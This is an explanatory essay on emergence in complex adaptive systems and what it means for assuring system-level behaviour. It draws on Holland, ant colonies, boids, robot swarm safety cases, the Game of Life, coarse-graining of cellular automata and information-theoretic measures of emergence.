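# Emergence in complex adaptive systems and the assurance of system-level behaviour

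## What are complex adaptive systems, and what does assuring one involve?

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and their surroundings, without central control. Examples include stock markets, whose parts are traders, as well as ecosystems, ant colonies, the immune system and motorway traffic. Such systems have properties that none of their parts has alone, such as a market's ability to crash. The appearance of these properties through interaction is called emergence, a term that philosophers and scientists define in several competing ways. Engineers now build complex adaptive systems on purpose, including swarms of robots and groups of AI programs. The people who will live or work beside these systems want grounds for confidence in how the whole will behave, and assurance is the work of providing them.

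### Holland's account

Much of the theory comes from John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, which are search methods modelled on biological evolution. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines complex adaptive systems as systems with large numbers of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. The agents act at the same time and send each other signals, as proteins do in a cell. Each agent follows rules of the form "IF this signal is present, THEN do that."

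In Holland's formal version, a signal is a string of ones and zeros. The IF part of a rule is a string of the same length that may also contain the mark #, which matches either digit. The signal 10011 satisfies the conditions 1#### and 10#11, but not 0####. The THEN part is a new signal, which may trigger further rules or move the component. Many rules can fire together, so a component can respond to an unfamiliar situation with a new combination of old rules and does not need a separate rule for every case.

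Adaptation means changing the rules, and it poses two problems. One is to work out which rules deserve credit for a success. A chess player learns at the end who won, but learns very little about which early moves made the difference. Holland's solution, the bucket brigade algorithm, gives every rule a number called its strength. When several rules match the current signals, the program calculates a bid for each one based on its strength. The rules with the highest bids post their signals, and the program transfers each winning rule's bid to the rules whose signals triggered it. Suppose that rule A turns an animal towards a smell, rule B moves it forward and rule C makes it eat. Eating strengthens C directly. On later occasions, C passes more to B, and B passes more to A. Credit for the meal eventually reaches A without any part of the system having to reconstruct the whole sequence.

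The other problem is replacing the rules that do badly. Random replacements would be hopeless; Holland compares them to random instructions in a computer program. A genetic algorithm instead takes strong rules as parents and recombines parts of them, on the assumption that parts that worked in good rules will work again in new ones.

In this account, components also carry internal models, which let them act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems*, a summary of an essay that Holland published in 1992, gives the example of an expected oil shortage that raises prices even if it never comes. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in a survey of Holland's work, explain how such a model can develop. The learner sorts states of the world into broad classes such as "moving object", learns which class tends to follow which, and splits the classes more finely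 (into "insect", say) as it gains experience. Forrest and Mitchell also describe an artificial stock market, built at the Santa Fe Institute, in which Holland and others replaced the perfectly rational traders of economic theory with traders that learned to forecast prices. The simulated market reproduced several features of real markets that had puzzled economists.

Holland's lists of defining properties varied. The 1992 essay has three, Smith and Bedau (2000) count seven in the 1995 book *Hidden Order*, and the 2006 paper has four, which do not include anticipation. The central idea varied less. In a passage of *Hidden Order* reproduced in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order* (2014), Holland wrote that these systems show "coherence under change" and do so "without central direction". They also do not settle into a stable equilibrium, and Forrest and Mitchell report that Holland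 considered a system that does so essentially dead. This complicates assurance because the rules an engineer tests may later change.

### A colony and a clock

A system can have many parts without being complex in this sense. Ottino's *Engineering complex systems* distinguishes complex systems from merely complicated ones, such as the finest mechanical watches. A watchmaker can understand each of a watch's thousand or so parts in isolation, take the watch apart and put it back together. One key defect may stop the watch, and it will not adapt.

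*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) studies harvester ants in the New Mexico desert. These ants lose water while they search for seeds and get water from the seeds they eat, so the number of ants out searching matters a good deal to the colony. No ant decides how many go out. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed, so foragers return faster when food is plentiful. In a narrow tunnel at the nest entrance, they brush antennae with ants that are waiting to go out, and the waiting ants leave sooner when these contacts are more frequent.

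In 62 field trials, researchers stopped foragers from returning to the nest for about three minutes. Departures fell, then recovered with a lag once returns resumed. In a simple model that accounts for this pattern, the departure rate rises by a fixed amount for each ant that returns with food, falls by a fixed amount for each ant that leaves, and never drops below a small floor. The model's simulated departures tracked returns more closely than the real ants' departures did. The colony therefore matches its foraging effort to the food supply across its whole territory through contacts between ants in a tunnel five to ten centimetres long. The foraging rate is a property of the colony and cannot be found by studying one ant alone.

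Van der Merwe (2023) disputes this division, arguing that systems which look complicated are complex on close analysis, that the boundary is vague, and that complexity is a matter of degree. This may well be right, but assurance doesn't need a sharp boundary. An engineer needs to know how much of the behaviour that matters follows from the parts taken one at a time, which can be nearly all of it for a watch and rather little for a colony.

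### Reynolds's flock

The standard small example is a computer program for animators. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show a flock of birds on screen without scripting the path of every bird. Each simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules, in this order of precedence:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from nearby boids before hitting them.
2. Velocity matching: fly at the same speed and in the same direction as nearby boids.
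3. Flock centering: stay close to nearby boids, by steering towards the middle of the group they form.

The order of the rules matters. In an early version, Reynolds averaged the accelerations that the rules produced. This worked fairly well until two of them pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out, and a boid might then carry on into a wall. In the later version, each boid has a limited amount of acceleration, which the program allocates to the most urgent rule first.

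Boids that start near one another soon form a flock, heading the same way at about the same speed and turning together. Small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock can split to pass an obstacle. None of the three rules refers to a flock, and each boid responds only to its neighbours. Reynolds found that this limit was essential to realistic flocking. An earlier version drew every boid towards the centre of the entire flock, which made the members of a scattered flock all rush inwards at once.

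Each boid is a component of this system, one of its interacting parts, as a robot, a driver or an AI program is in others. The flock has a system-level property, flying in one direction, which we can describe without referring to any particular boid. Measuring this property requires a macro variable, a quantity computed from the state of all the components, such as the average heading. To compute it, we can represent each boid's heading as an arrow of length one and average the arrows. The average arrow's length is close to one if the boids are aligned, and close to zero if their headings are scattered evenly in all directions, because the arrows then cancel. For a single boid the length is always exactly one, so it is informative only for a group.

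Boids do not learn, so a flock of them would not count as a complex adaptive system under Holland's stricter definition. Holland (2007), in *Emergence*, still named the program as a simulation that exhibits emergence. Reynolds wrote every rule, and the program was fully deterministic apart from randomised starting conditions, but Reynolds could not predict how a flock would move. Reynolds enjoyed these surprises less as deadlines approached. Reynolds had two pieces of evidence that the flocks were realistic: they roughly agreed with some published statistics on real flocks and schools, and viewers recognised them at once. That is enough for a film, but a swarm of robots moving among people needs stronger evidence.

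### The vocabulary of assurance

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023) proposes a process for assuring the safety of robot swarms, using the definition of assurance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary for systems and software engineering. Assurance is all the planned and systematic work done to provide "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality". Adequate confidence is less than certainty, and it concerns requirements, so somebody must first write down what the system is supposed to do. The work includes conforming to standards, verification and validation. It also includes certification, in which an authority examines the evidence and approves the system for use.

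Even engineers confuse verification and validation. Snoderly and Faisandier, in *System Verification*, define verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a thing meets its specified requirements. Validation, according to *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, concerns whether the system achieves its intended purpose in the place where people will operate it. In NASA's handbook, verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?"

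Abeywickrama and Wilson give the example of a robot swarm that runs the cloakroom at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests, taking in jackets, storing them and bringing them back. One requirement is that every robot stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest. Measuring the robots' speeds near guests is verification, while validation here involves finding out whether people at a real event get their jackets back and come to no harm in the crush at the end of the evening.

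A safety case brings the results together in an argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, as quoted in the ministry's guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024), describes it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must show that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting, so a sound safety case for a cloakroom swarm serving fifty guests does not cover the same swarm serving ten thousand.

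### Checking part by part

Engineers have an established routine for producing such evidence. They write down what the system must do, divide the requirements among subsystems and then among components, build the components, and check each against its own specification. Then they assemble the components in stages, checking the result at each stage, and finally test the complete system. This routine is called the V model because the usual diagram of it runs down one side from requirements to components and up the other from components to the finished system.

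This routine also covers the whole system. Snoderly and Faisandier say engineers should check the complete system and each element against their own requirements, and examine every interface and interaction when elements are combined. NASA asks for end-to-end tests on as much of the assembled mission as practical, and ranks them among the most important tests a systems engineer can take part in.

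But the routine relies on a fixed design. NASA carries out the verification programme once for each design, however many flight units it builds, as long as the design does not change. In a swarm, the number of units is part of the design, because a doorway that fifty robots pass through easily may jam with five hundred. In the systems Holland described, the rules keep changing after testing ends.

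The routine also relies on dividing the requirement on the whole into requirements on the parts, so that the whole meets its requirement if every part meets its own and the connections fit. This works for a watch, but Holland argued that it doesn't work for complex adaptive systems, because studying the parts and adding up their behaviours leaves out the interactions. Abeywickrama and Wilson doubt that the V model suits systems with emergent behaviour. They also point out that the existing ISO safety standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots, not swarms.

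The cloakroom shows how the division fails. One requirement obliges every robot outside the delivery area to move at least once every 100 seconds. Another allows at most 10 per cent of the swarm to stand still there, and a robot counts as standing still after ten seconds without movement. If the robots converge on a crowded corner and each waits 90 seconds for the others to pass, every robot obeys its own rule, yet the whole swarm counts as stationary for 80 of those seconds, ten times what the cap allows. A stricter rule that each robot move every ten seconds would keep the swarm within the cap if obeyed, but a robot in the corner can move only if its neighbours have left it room. The behaviour that needs assuring belongs to the swarm and is not in any component's specification. No instruction in the robots' programs causes the jam, just as no line of Reynolds's program tells the boids to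 form a flock.

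## What does it mean for a property to emerge?

The jam in the cloakroom is a property of the swarm, not of any single robot. Writers on emergence mostly agree that an emergent property must belong to the whole system and not to any single part. They disagree about what else it needs, and this matters for assurance. Under one definition, engineers have to simulate the whole system. Under another, even a perfect simulation would miss the property, and under a third, engineers should look for a simpler description of the whole. The definitions are easier to compare using a system with a few exact rules.

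### The glider

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All the cells change together, one step at a time, by two rules:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and dies otherwise.

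*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) describes some of the patterns that follow. Some never change, some blink, and one, the glider, travels. A glider has five living cells: three in a row, a fourth directly above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth one row higher and one column to the left. It cycles through four phases, so after four steps the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. No cell has moved, because cells can only switch on and off. The glider persists even though only one of its original five cells is alive after four steps and none is alive after eight.

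Gliders can also serve as parts. A pattern called a glider gun emits a new glider at regular intervals, and an "eater" destroys any glider that runs into it. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, in which a glider stands for one and a gap for zero. To build a NOT gate, we can aim a gun's steady stream across the input stream so that gliders that meet destroy each other. The gun's gliders then get through only where the input has a gap, which turns ones into zeros and zeros into ones. Guns and eaters also make AND and OR gates, and Conway proved that a suitable arrangement of such gates can carry out any computation.

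### More than a sum

The loosest definition is nominal emergence, under which a property of a system is emergent if none of the system's basic elements has it (Fromm, *Types and Forms of Emergence*). The glider's movement qualifies because cells cannot travel, but nearly every other system also has properties that qualify. Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that even filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties. For assurance, nominal emergence implies only that someone should check the whole as well as the parts, which systems engineers already do.

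Holland also required emergent patterns to follow rules of their own. In chess, a few rules govern the pieces, but players also recognise patterns such as the pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The rules for these patterns are strategies, which cannot contradict the rules of the game but do not come from adding up the rules for each piece. Holland thought that much of science has this form, with selected combinations of elements at one level serving as the elements of the next, as when atoms combine into molecules. In Life, cells form gliders, which can be combined into gates and then into a computer.

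The number of living cells on a grid is a sum in Holland's sense. We can count each half of the grid and add the results, and rearranging the cells doesn't change the total. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argues that adding and averaging can never produce an emergent property, because they ignore how the parts are organised. An average can still help to measure an emergent property, as the average heading does for a flock. Five living cells placed far apart all die at the next step because none has a living neighbour, but the same five arranged as a glider form a pattern that moves across the grid. Interactions between the cells fully explain this difference, but an inventory of the cells doesn't capture it.

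If Holland is right, an engineer should work with the building blocks. Someone designing a computer in Life can think about gliders and gates and ignore individual cells, as long as every glider arrives intact. A stray live cell in a glider's path can destroy it, so the higher-level rules hold only under conditions that the designer has to establish and protect. Holland also hoped for a theory of "lever points", small actions with large desirable effects, such as vaccination. People mostly find these by trial and error.

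In *More Is Different* (1972), whose title became the subject's slogan, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. He rejected the "constructionist hypothesis" that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe, which he thought fails because of scale and complexity. In large aggregates of particles, he wrote, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and he considered research into them as fundamental as any other.

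Anderson offered broken symmetry as the mechanism. A large system can settle into a state that has less symmetry than the laws governing it. For example, the laws of physics are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal sit at particular points. Life shows something similar on a small scale, as its rules treat all four diagonal directions alike but each glider travels in only one. For an engineer, Anderson's argument means that a complete and correct specification of every component may still leave the system's behaviour unknown, but the argument includes no method for determining that behaviour.

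### Derivable, but only by simulation

Bedau's definition is more exact. It describes a system in terms of its parts, a "microdynamic", which is the rule by which the parts change state, and external conditions, which include the system's starting state, any later input from outside, and any chance events along the way. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". Simulation applies the microdynamic one step at a time, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to look. By contrast, a formula can give the balance of a savings account at a fixed rate of interest after fifty years without calculating the balance for each earlier year.

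By this standard a lone glider hardly counts as emergent. Four steps of simulation show that it repeats its shape one cell further along its diagonal, so we can calculate that after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells. Bedau's better example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five living cells, which grows irregularly and throws off gliders and debris. Bedau asks whether it grows forever and answers that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving some stationary and blinking pieces and a few gliders, and nobody has found a way to derive that number from the two rules without going through the steps.

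Bedau means this as a fact about the system: even an ideal calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. Some philosophers doubt it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that the definition concerns only what people can know. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological*, defends an objective reading, in which a simulation is incompressible if no shorter computation would give the same result, regardless of anyone's cognitive abilities. This seems right, but it is usually very hard to show that no shortcut exists. Because Life can carry out any computation, no single method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, though shortcuts may exist for particular patterns. A method that worked for every pattern would also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible.

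If the behaviour that matters in a swarm is weakly emergent, engineers have to simulate the swarm or run the real one, and they learn little from each trial. One simulation of the cloakroom covers one starting arrangement of robots and one sequence of guest arrivals and wheel slips. Bedau notes that establishing a general law about an emergent state requires simulations across many starting conditions. Simulations also contain so much accidental detail that a simpler explanation can be hard to see, so an engineer might simulate ten thousand evenings without a jam and still not know what prevented one.

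### Strong emergence

Chalmers uses the terms differently. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. He gives gliders as an example of weak emergence, since they may be surprising but follow from the rules and the starting pattern.

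Chalmers sees exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. One argument is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain could still not deduce what it is like to see red. If so, nature must contain further laws that connect brain states to experiences. Bedau criticises a related conception, in which the whole also has causal influence on its parts that does not come from the parts themselves. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and, worse, useless to science. Philosophers defending it all cited the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most about twenty-five years old.

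Strong emergence would be a serious problem for assurance. If a jam were strongly emergent, even a perfect simulation of every robot, wheel and guest would not reveal it, and engineers could learn of it only by watching the real swarm. But there is no good reason to think that jams are strongly emergent, since physics and the robots' programs appear to determine everything the robots do. SEBoK's article on emergence says that many engineers see limited value in the idea of a genuinely unpredictable property.

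The same article also uses "strong emergence" for behaviour that nobody expected until a simulation, a test or real operation exposed it. Its example is the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which it describes as a cascade of shutdowns without any equipment failure. Some systems engineers would call such a blackout strongly emergent, but Chalmers would not. In an accident report, the phrase may mean only that nobody had thought of the hazard, which is a problem engineers can address.

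### A shorter description that still predicts

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets coarse-graining as the minimum condition for emergence. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of the components with a few variables that describe the whole. The new description must be shorter, and it must still predict what happens without reference to the components. Fluid dynamics, the paper's example, uses bulk quantities such as pressure instead of following each molecule. A jump in a language model's test scores would not be enough to show emergence, and the change need not be sudden or surprising.

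The lone glider, which barely counted as emergent for Bedau, is a model case for Krakauer and colleagues. A grid of a thousand by a thousand cells takes a million bits to describe, one for each cell. If the grid contains only a single glider, 24 bits are enough: ten for its row, ten for its column, two for its direction and two for its phase. Those 24 bits are also enough to predict the grid's future perfectly, as long as nothing gets in the glider's way. Bedau's definition picks out behaviour that no shortcut can predict, whereas Krakauer and colleagues require a shortcut. This makes their kind of emergence useful to an engineer, who can state requirements in terms of a few variables and predict whether the system will meet them.

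How often such a description exists is partly an empirical question. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied elementary cellular automata, which are even simpler than Life. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Stephen Wolfram, who classified these rules, proposed that most of the complex-looking ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method predicts their behaviour much faster than running them.

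Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells. For each rule A, they looked for a projection P, which turns every block into a single coarse cell, and a coarse rule B that satisfied the equation

P(Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for every possible set of three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. Here Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃) is the content of the middle block after N steps of the original rule. The equation requires that running the original system for N steps and then zooming out give the same result as zooming out first and running the coarse system for one step. It has to hold exactly.

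They found solutions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells in threes and colour a coarse cell black only when all three are black, the coarse system follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. We can then easily predict the fate of any large black region, although the fine detail remains hard to predict. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping its cells in twos gives a coarse system with three states that correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

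This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from irreducibility that complex systems are hopeless, but the 240 systems are not necessarily predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld call them "compactable", and reserve "predictable" for systems with some description that is not itself irreducible. The coarse rule can be as intractable as the original. For example, rule 110 can carry out any computation, and with blocks of six cells their method reduced its 64 kinds of block only to 63. They also found a completely predictable coarse version of rule 110, in which a coarse cell is black only if its block reads 01010. Rule 110 can never produce that sequence, so every coarse cell is white after one step and stays white. They did better with a 14-state automaton that can also carry out any computation. It has a coarse version with four states in which nothing ever changes, and which preserves information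 about three kinds of lasting structure.

The remaining 16 rules are unresolved. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new reductions from one elementary rule to another, but none for those 16. They know of no way to prove that none exists.

The reduction of rule 110 to a blank row may seem trivial to physicists, but it might not to an engineer. Many safety requirements have the form "this arrangement will never occur", and here such a statement holds for a system whose behaviour nobody can predict in general. But the system determines which arrangements are impossible, and the dangerous ones may not be among them.

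Somebody also has to find the coarse description. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, compared ways of predicting large-scale outcomes in Life. Simple models of the whole system predicted well once Schmickl had fitted them to simulation data, but a model built from the behaviour of individual cells failed badly. (Schmickl's "strong" cannot have Chalmers's meaning, because everything in Life follows from its rules.) An engineer may therefore have to run a good number of simulations before a coarse description can replace many further ones, and can trust the description only in conditions similar to those already simulated.

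### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems by where their structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple elements interact in simple ways to produce something complex. Their examples come from physics and chemistry, and Life also fits. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the components take in structure from a complex environment through evolution, learning or training. Complex adaptive systems are knowledge-in systems.

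The distinction makes emergence harder to establish for anything people have trained or designed. Every engineered system has high-level behaviour that does not depend on microscopic details, but people rarely call that behaviour emergent because the designers intended it. By contrast, nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure. If extensive training has simply programmed a behaviour into a system, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent either. For knowledge-in systems, they want evidence about the internal mechanism as well as the outward behaviour.

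The rules of a knowledge-out system are short and the same everywhere, and the engineer's difficulty is working out their consequences. In a knowledge-in system, the rules themselves are uncertain because they depend on what each component has experienced and may keep changing. A swarm of identical robots with fixed programs is closer to the first kind, and a market of learning traders is closer to the second. To simulate the market well, an engineer would need a model of what the traders have learned, which may be harder to get than a model of how they trade.

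### In the system or in the observer?

In a 1990 note appended to the 2002 paper, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property", one that depends partly on how interesting an observer finds something and how hard it is for that observer to deduce. Holland rejected a similar suggestion, replying that we can define patterns rigorously "without reference to eyes". I think Holland's position is more useful for assurance. Surprise matters because engineers do not prepare for hazards that have not occurred to them, but a jam is still a hazard when somebody has predicted it.

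Ryan tries to separate what belongs to the observer from what belongs to the system. The resolution of a description is the finest distinction it makes, and its scope is the set of components and moments it covers. If two descriptions of a system differ only in resolution, we can calculate the coarser one from the finer one, so any property visible in the coarse description was already present in the fine one. Ryan argues that if the property seemed to be missing, this was a limitation of the observer. But a system described at a wider scope can have properties that are absent from every smaller part. Ryan's example is a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist, made from a single loop of triangles that each span its full width. The whole strip has only one side, but if we remove any triangle, what remains has two.

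Another of Ryan's examples is a method for sharing a secret number. The number is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and five people each receive one other point on the curve. Any three of them can reconstruct the parabola and read off the secret, but two cannot, because parabolas through their two points can cross the axis at any height. (The real scheme uses a form of arithmetic that makes every possible secret equally likely.) Some information measures of emergence are meant to capture situations like this, where information is available only from several parts together.

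Whether an observer sees the glider move also depends on the scope of the observation. A record of one cell shows only that cell switching on and off, and a record of one moment shows a stationary shape. Seeing the glider complete its cycle takes several cells and five successive moments.

For assurance, this means drawing the system boundary widely enough. Ryan would list the properties of interest, find the smallest set of components that has each one, and include all of those sets. For example, the ability to open a door belongs to the key and the lock together. Similarly, the safety of a cloakroom swarm belongs to the robots, the guests and the doorway together, so a study of the robots alone would be too narrow.

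Ryan also claims that no simulation can reliably predict the properties of a configuration that has never occurred before, because several theories will fit past observations and we can choose between them only by experiment. This seems too strong for the Game of Life, whose rules are exact and complete, but it is reasonable for robots, because their simulators depend on theories of how friction, sensors and people behave.

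Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, object that scope and resolution are not enough, because the observer's knowledge also matters. They imagine six evenly spaced dots moving round a circle at constant speed. The dots may be parts of one rigid wheel, which Vega and Nowzari count as no emergence. They may be separate objects carried round by an outside force, which is nominal emergence. Or they may be robots, either with a simple rule to turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they don't, or with a more elaborate controller designed to form a circle. Both robot cases are weak emergence. The dots move identically in all four cases, so how observers classify the motion depends on what they believe about the dots. Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence is ultimately subjective.

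That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the four circles are four different systems, and an observer who looked inside could tell them apart. Similarly, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the choice of a coarse description is only partly subjective, since the system determines which descriptions are valid and the observer picks one of them. But the example does expose a weakness in evidence that consists only of observed behaviour. Suppose that one of the six dots stops. If they are parts of a wheel, all six stop. If an outside force is carrying them, the other five may continue as before, and if they are robots steering by sight, the circle may break up. An engineer who had only recordings of the six dots circling normally could not tell which of these to expect.

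## Can emergence be measured?

In Ryan's secret-sharing scheme, three people together hold information that no two of them have. Researchers have built measures of emergence using information theory, which can quantify such information in bits. For an engineer, a high score would suggest that monitoring a swarm's robots one at a time could miss something about the whole swarm. One group of measures divides up the information that components carry about the future. Another compares a detailed causal model of a system with a coarser one, and the two approaches can give conflicting results for the same system.

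### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable Y is H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)), where p(y) is the probability of each value y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the average amount by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. It is 1 bit if X is a copy of a fair coin toss Y, and 0 if X and Y are separate tosses.

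Several components may together carry a bit of information about an outcome, but mutual information alone does not show how that bit is spread among them. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits it up. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

Red is redundant information, which either source provides by itself. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique information, which only X₁ and only X₂ provide, respectively. Syn is synergy, which the two sources provide only together. The information a single source provides about Y is its unique part plus the redundant part, so I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂.

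Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If only one bit is known, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each source alone provides no information about Y. None of the four terms can be negative, so Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are all zero. The two sources together determine Y, so they provide 1 bit of information in total, all of it synergy.

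Now suppose that X₁, X₂ and Y are all copies of one fair bit. Each source alone provides 1 bit about Y, and the two together still provide 1 bit. Adding the second source to the first gains nothing, so Un₂ and Syn are zero. By the same argument with the sources swapped, Un₁ is also zero, so the whole bit is redundant.

The two systems also fail differently. If we lose one source, the remaining copy still determines Y, but in the exclusive-or system Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe this as a general trade-off, in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy makes it efficient but fragile. They want AI researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if its components carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task.

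### The whole against the sum of its parts

To apply this to a system that changes over time, we can take the components' present states as the sources and the system's future as the target. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, define a macro variable as emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single component does. They proved that a system has such a variable exactly when its components have synergy about their joint future. That synergy is hard to compute in a large system, so they also derived a simpler criterion, Ψ (psi):

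Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

V is the macro variable and Xₖ is the state of component k. The first term is the information V carries about its own next value. We then subtract the information each component individually carries about that value.

In a simple example, three bits start at random. At each step they jump to a random arrangement with the same parity, so an even number of ones stays even and an odd number stays odd. If V is the parity, its current value determines its next value, so the first term is 1 bit. Any single bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the parity is even or odd, so each of the three subtracted terms is 0, and Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1. The parity persists although nobody could predict any individual bit, even from a complete record of all three. Rosas and colleagues call such a feature "a sort of statistical ghost". The parity is not weakly emergent in Bedau's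 sense, because we can predict it a million steps ahead without a simulation.

If three components all hold copies of one bit that never changes, and V is their shared value, then V again carries 1 bit about its own future, but so does each component. Therefore Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2. The result is negative because the formula subtracts the same bit three times, once for each component.

This repeated subtraction can hide real emergence. Suppose each of the three components has two bits, one belonging to the parity system and one a copy of the shared value, and V records both the parity and the shared value. V then carries 2 bits about its own future, and each component carries 1 bit about V's future through the shared value. So Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, although the parity is as emergent as before. With n components, Ψ = 2 − n, which is −98 for a hundred components. A positive Ψ establishes emergence in Rosas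 and colleagues' sense, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive, and large systems whose components share a lot of information are the most likely to get a negative score.

An engineer who set V to the parity alone would get Ψ = 1 again, but would first have to suspect that parity mattered. Riedl and Rosas report that a computer can now search for a suitable V by adjusting it to increase Ψ.

Rosas and colleagues tried the criterion on two familiar systems. In the Game of Life, they placed two patterns, such as gliders, facing each other on a grid of 225 cells and ran the game for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of pattern were present, regardless of position. V carried 0.99 bits of information about its own final value, and Ψ was 0.58. They also simulated ten of Reynolds's boids, with the flock's centre of mass as V, and varied how strongly the boids avoided each other. Ψ was positive only for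 intermediate avoidance. With strong avoidance, the boids scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, they circled a steady centre, which was easy to predict from the whole flock but also from individual boids, so Ψ was negative. The result for the scattered boids fits the common-sense view that there is no flock to find, but the result for the circling boids may only reflect redundancy.

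### Effective information

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses effective information to measure whether a coarse description of a system can capture its causes and effects better than a detailed one. Effective information is the mutual information between the state we set the system to and the state that follows, when we set it to each of its states equally often. If a coarse-grained version has more effective information than the original, Hoel calls the gain causal emergence.

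Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it always stays at D. If we set each state equally often, the four next states are equally likely, so our uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing which state we set reduces that uncertainty to log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits for A, B or C, since three next states are possible, and to zero for D. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

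If we merge A, B and C into a single state M, then M always leads to M, and D always leads to D. Setting each of these two states half the time gives exactly 1 bit. The coarse description gives 0.19 bits more than the detailed one because the detail it leaves out is noise.

But we have also changed how often we choose D, from a quarter of the time to half. If we chose D half the time in the detailed system as well, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the detailed description would also have 1 bit. If we chose D only a quarter of the time in the coarse system, the coarse description would have 0.81 bits. The change in probabilities therefore accounts for the entire gain. Rosas and colleagues point to the general theorem behind this, the data processing inequality, which implies that a coarse description cannot carry more information than the detailed one if both use the same probabilities.

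Hoel defends the equal weights by analogy with randomised trials, in which experimenters assign treatments at random so that the results reflect the treatments and not people's habits. Rosas and colleagues object that this counts transitions the system may never make. Our four-state system never reaches D from any other state, yet the coarse description's single bit concerns only the difference between D and the rest. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, call the equal weights "an artificial addition to the analysis of a natural system". They also object that Hoel's method can merge states with different effects and then average those effects. Under Hoel's method, setting a thermostat to 80°F has the average effect of every arrangement of air molecules with that temperature, including very uneven ones. The same would apply to setting the density of a robot swarm, if robots spread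 through a room and robots packed into a corner counted as one state.

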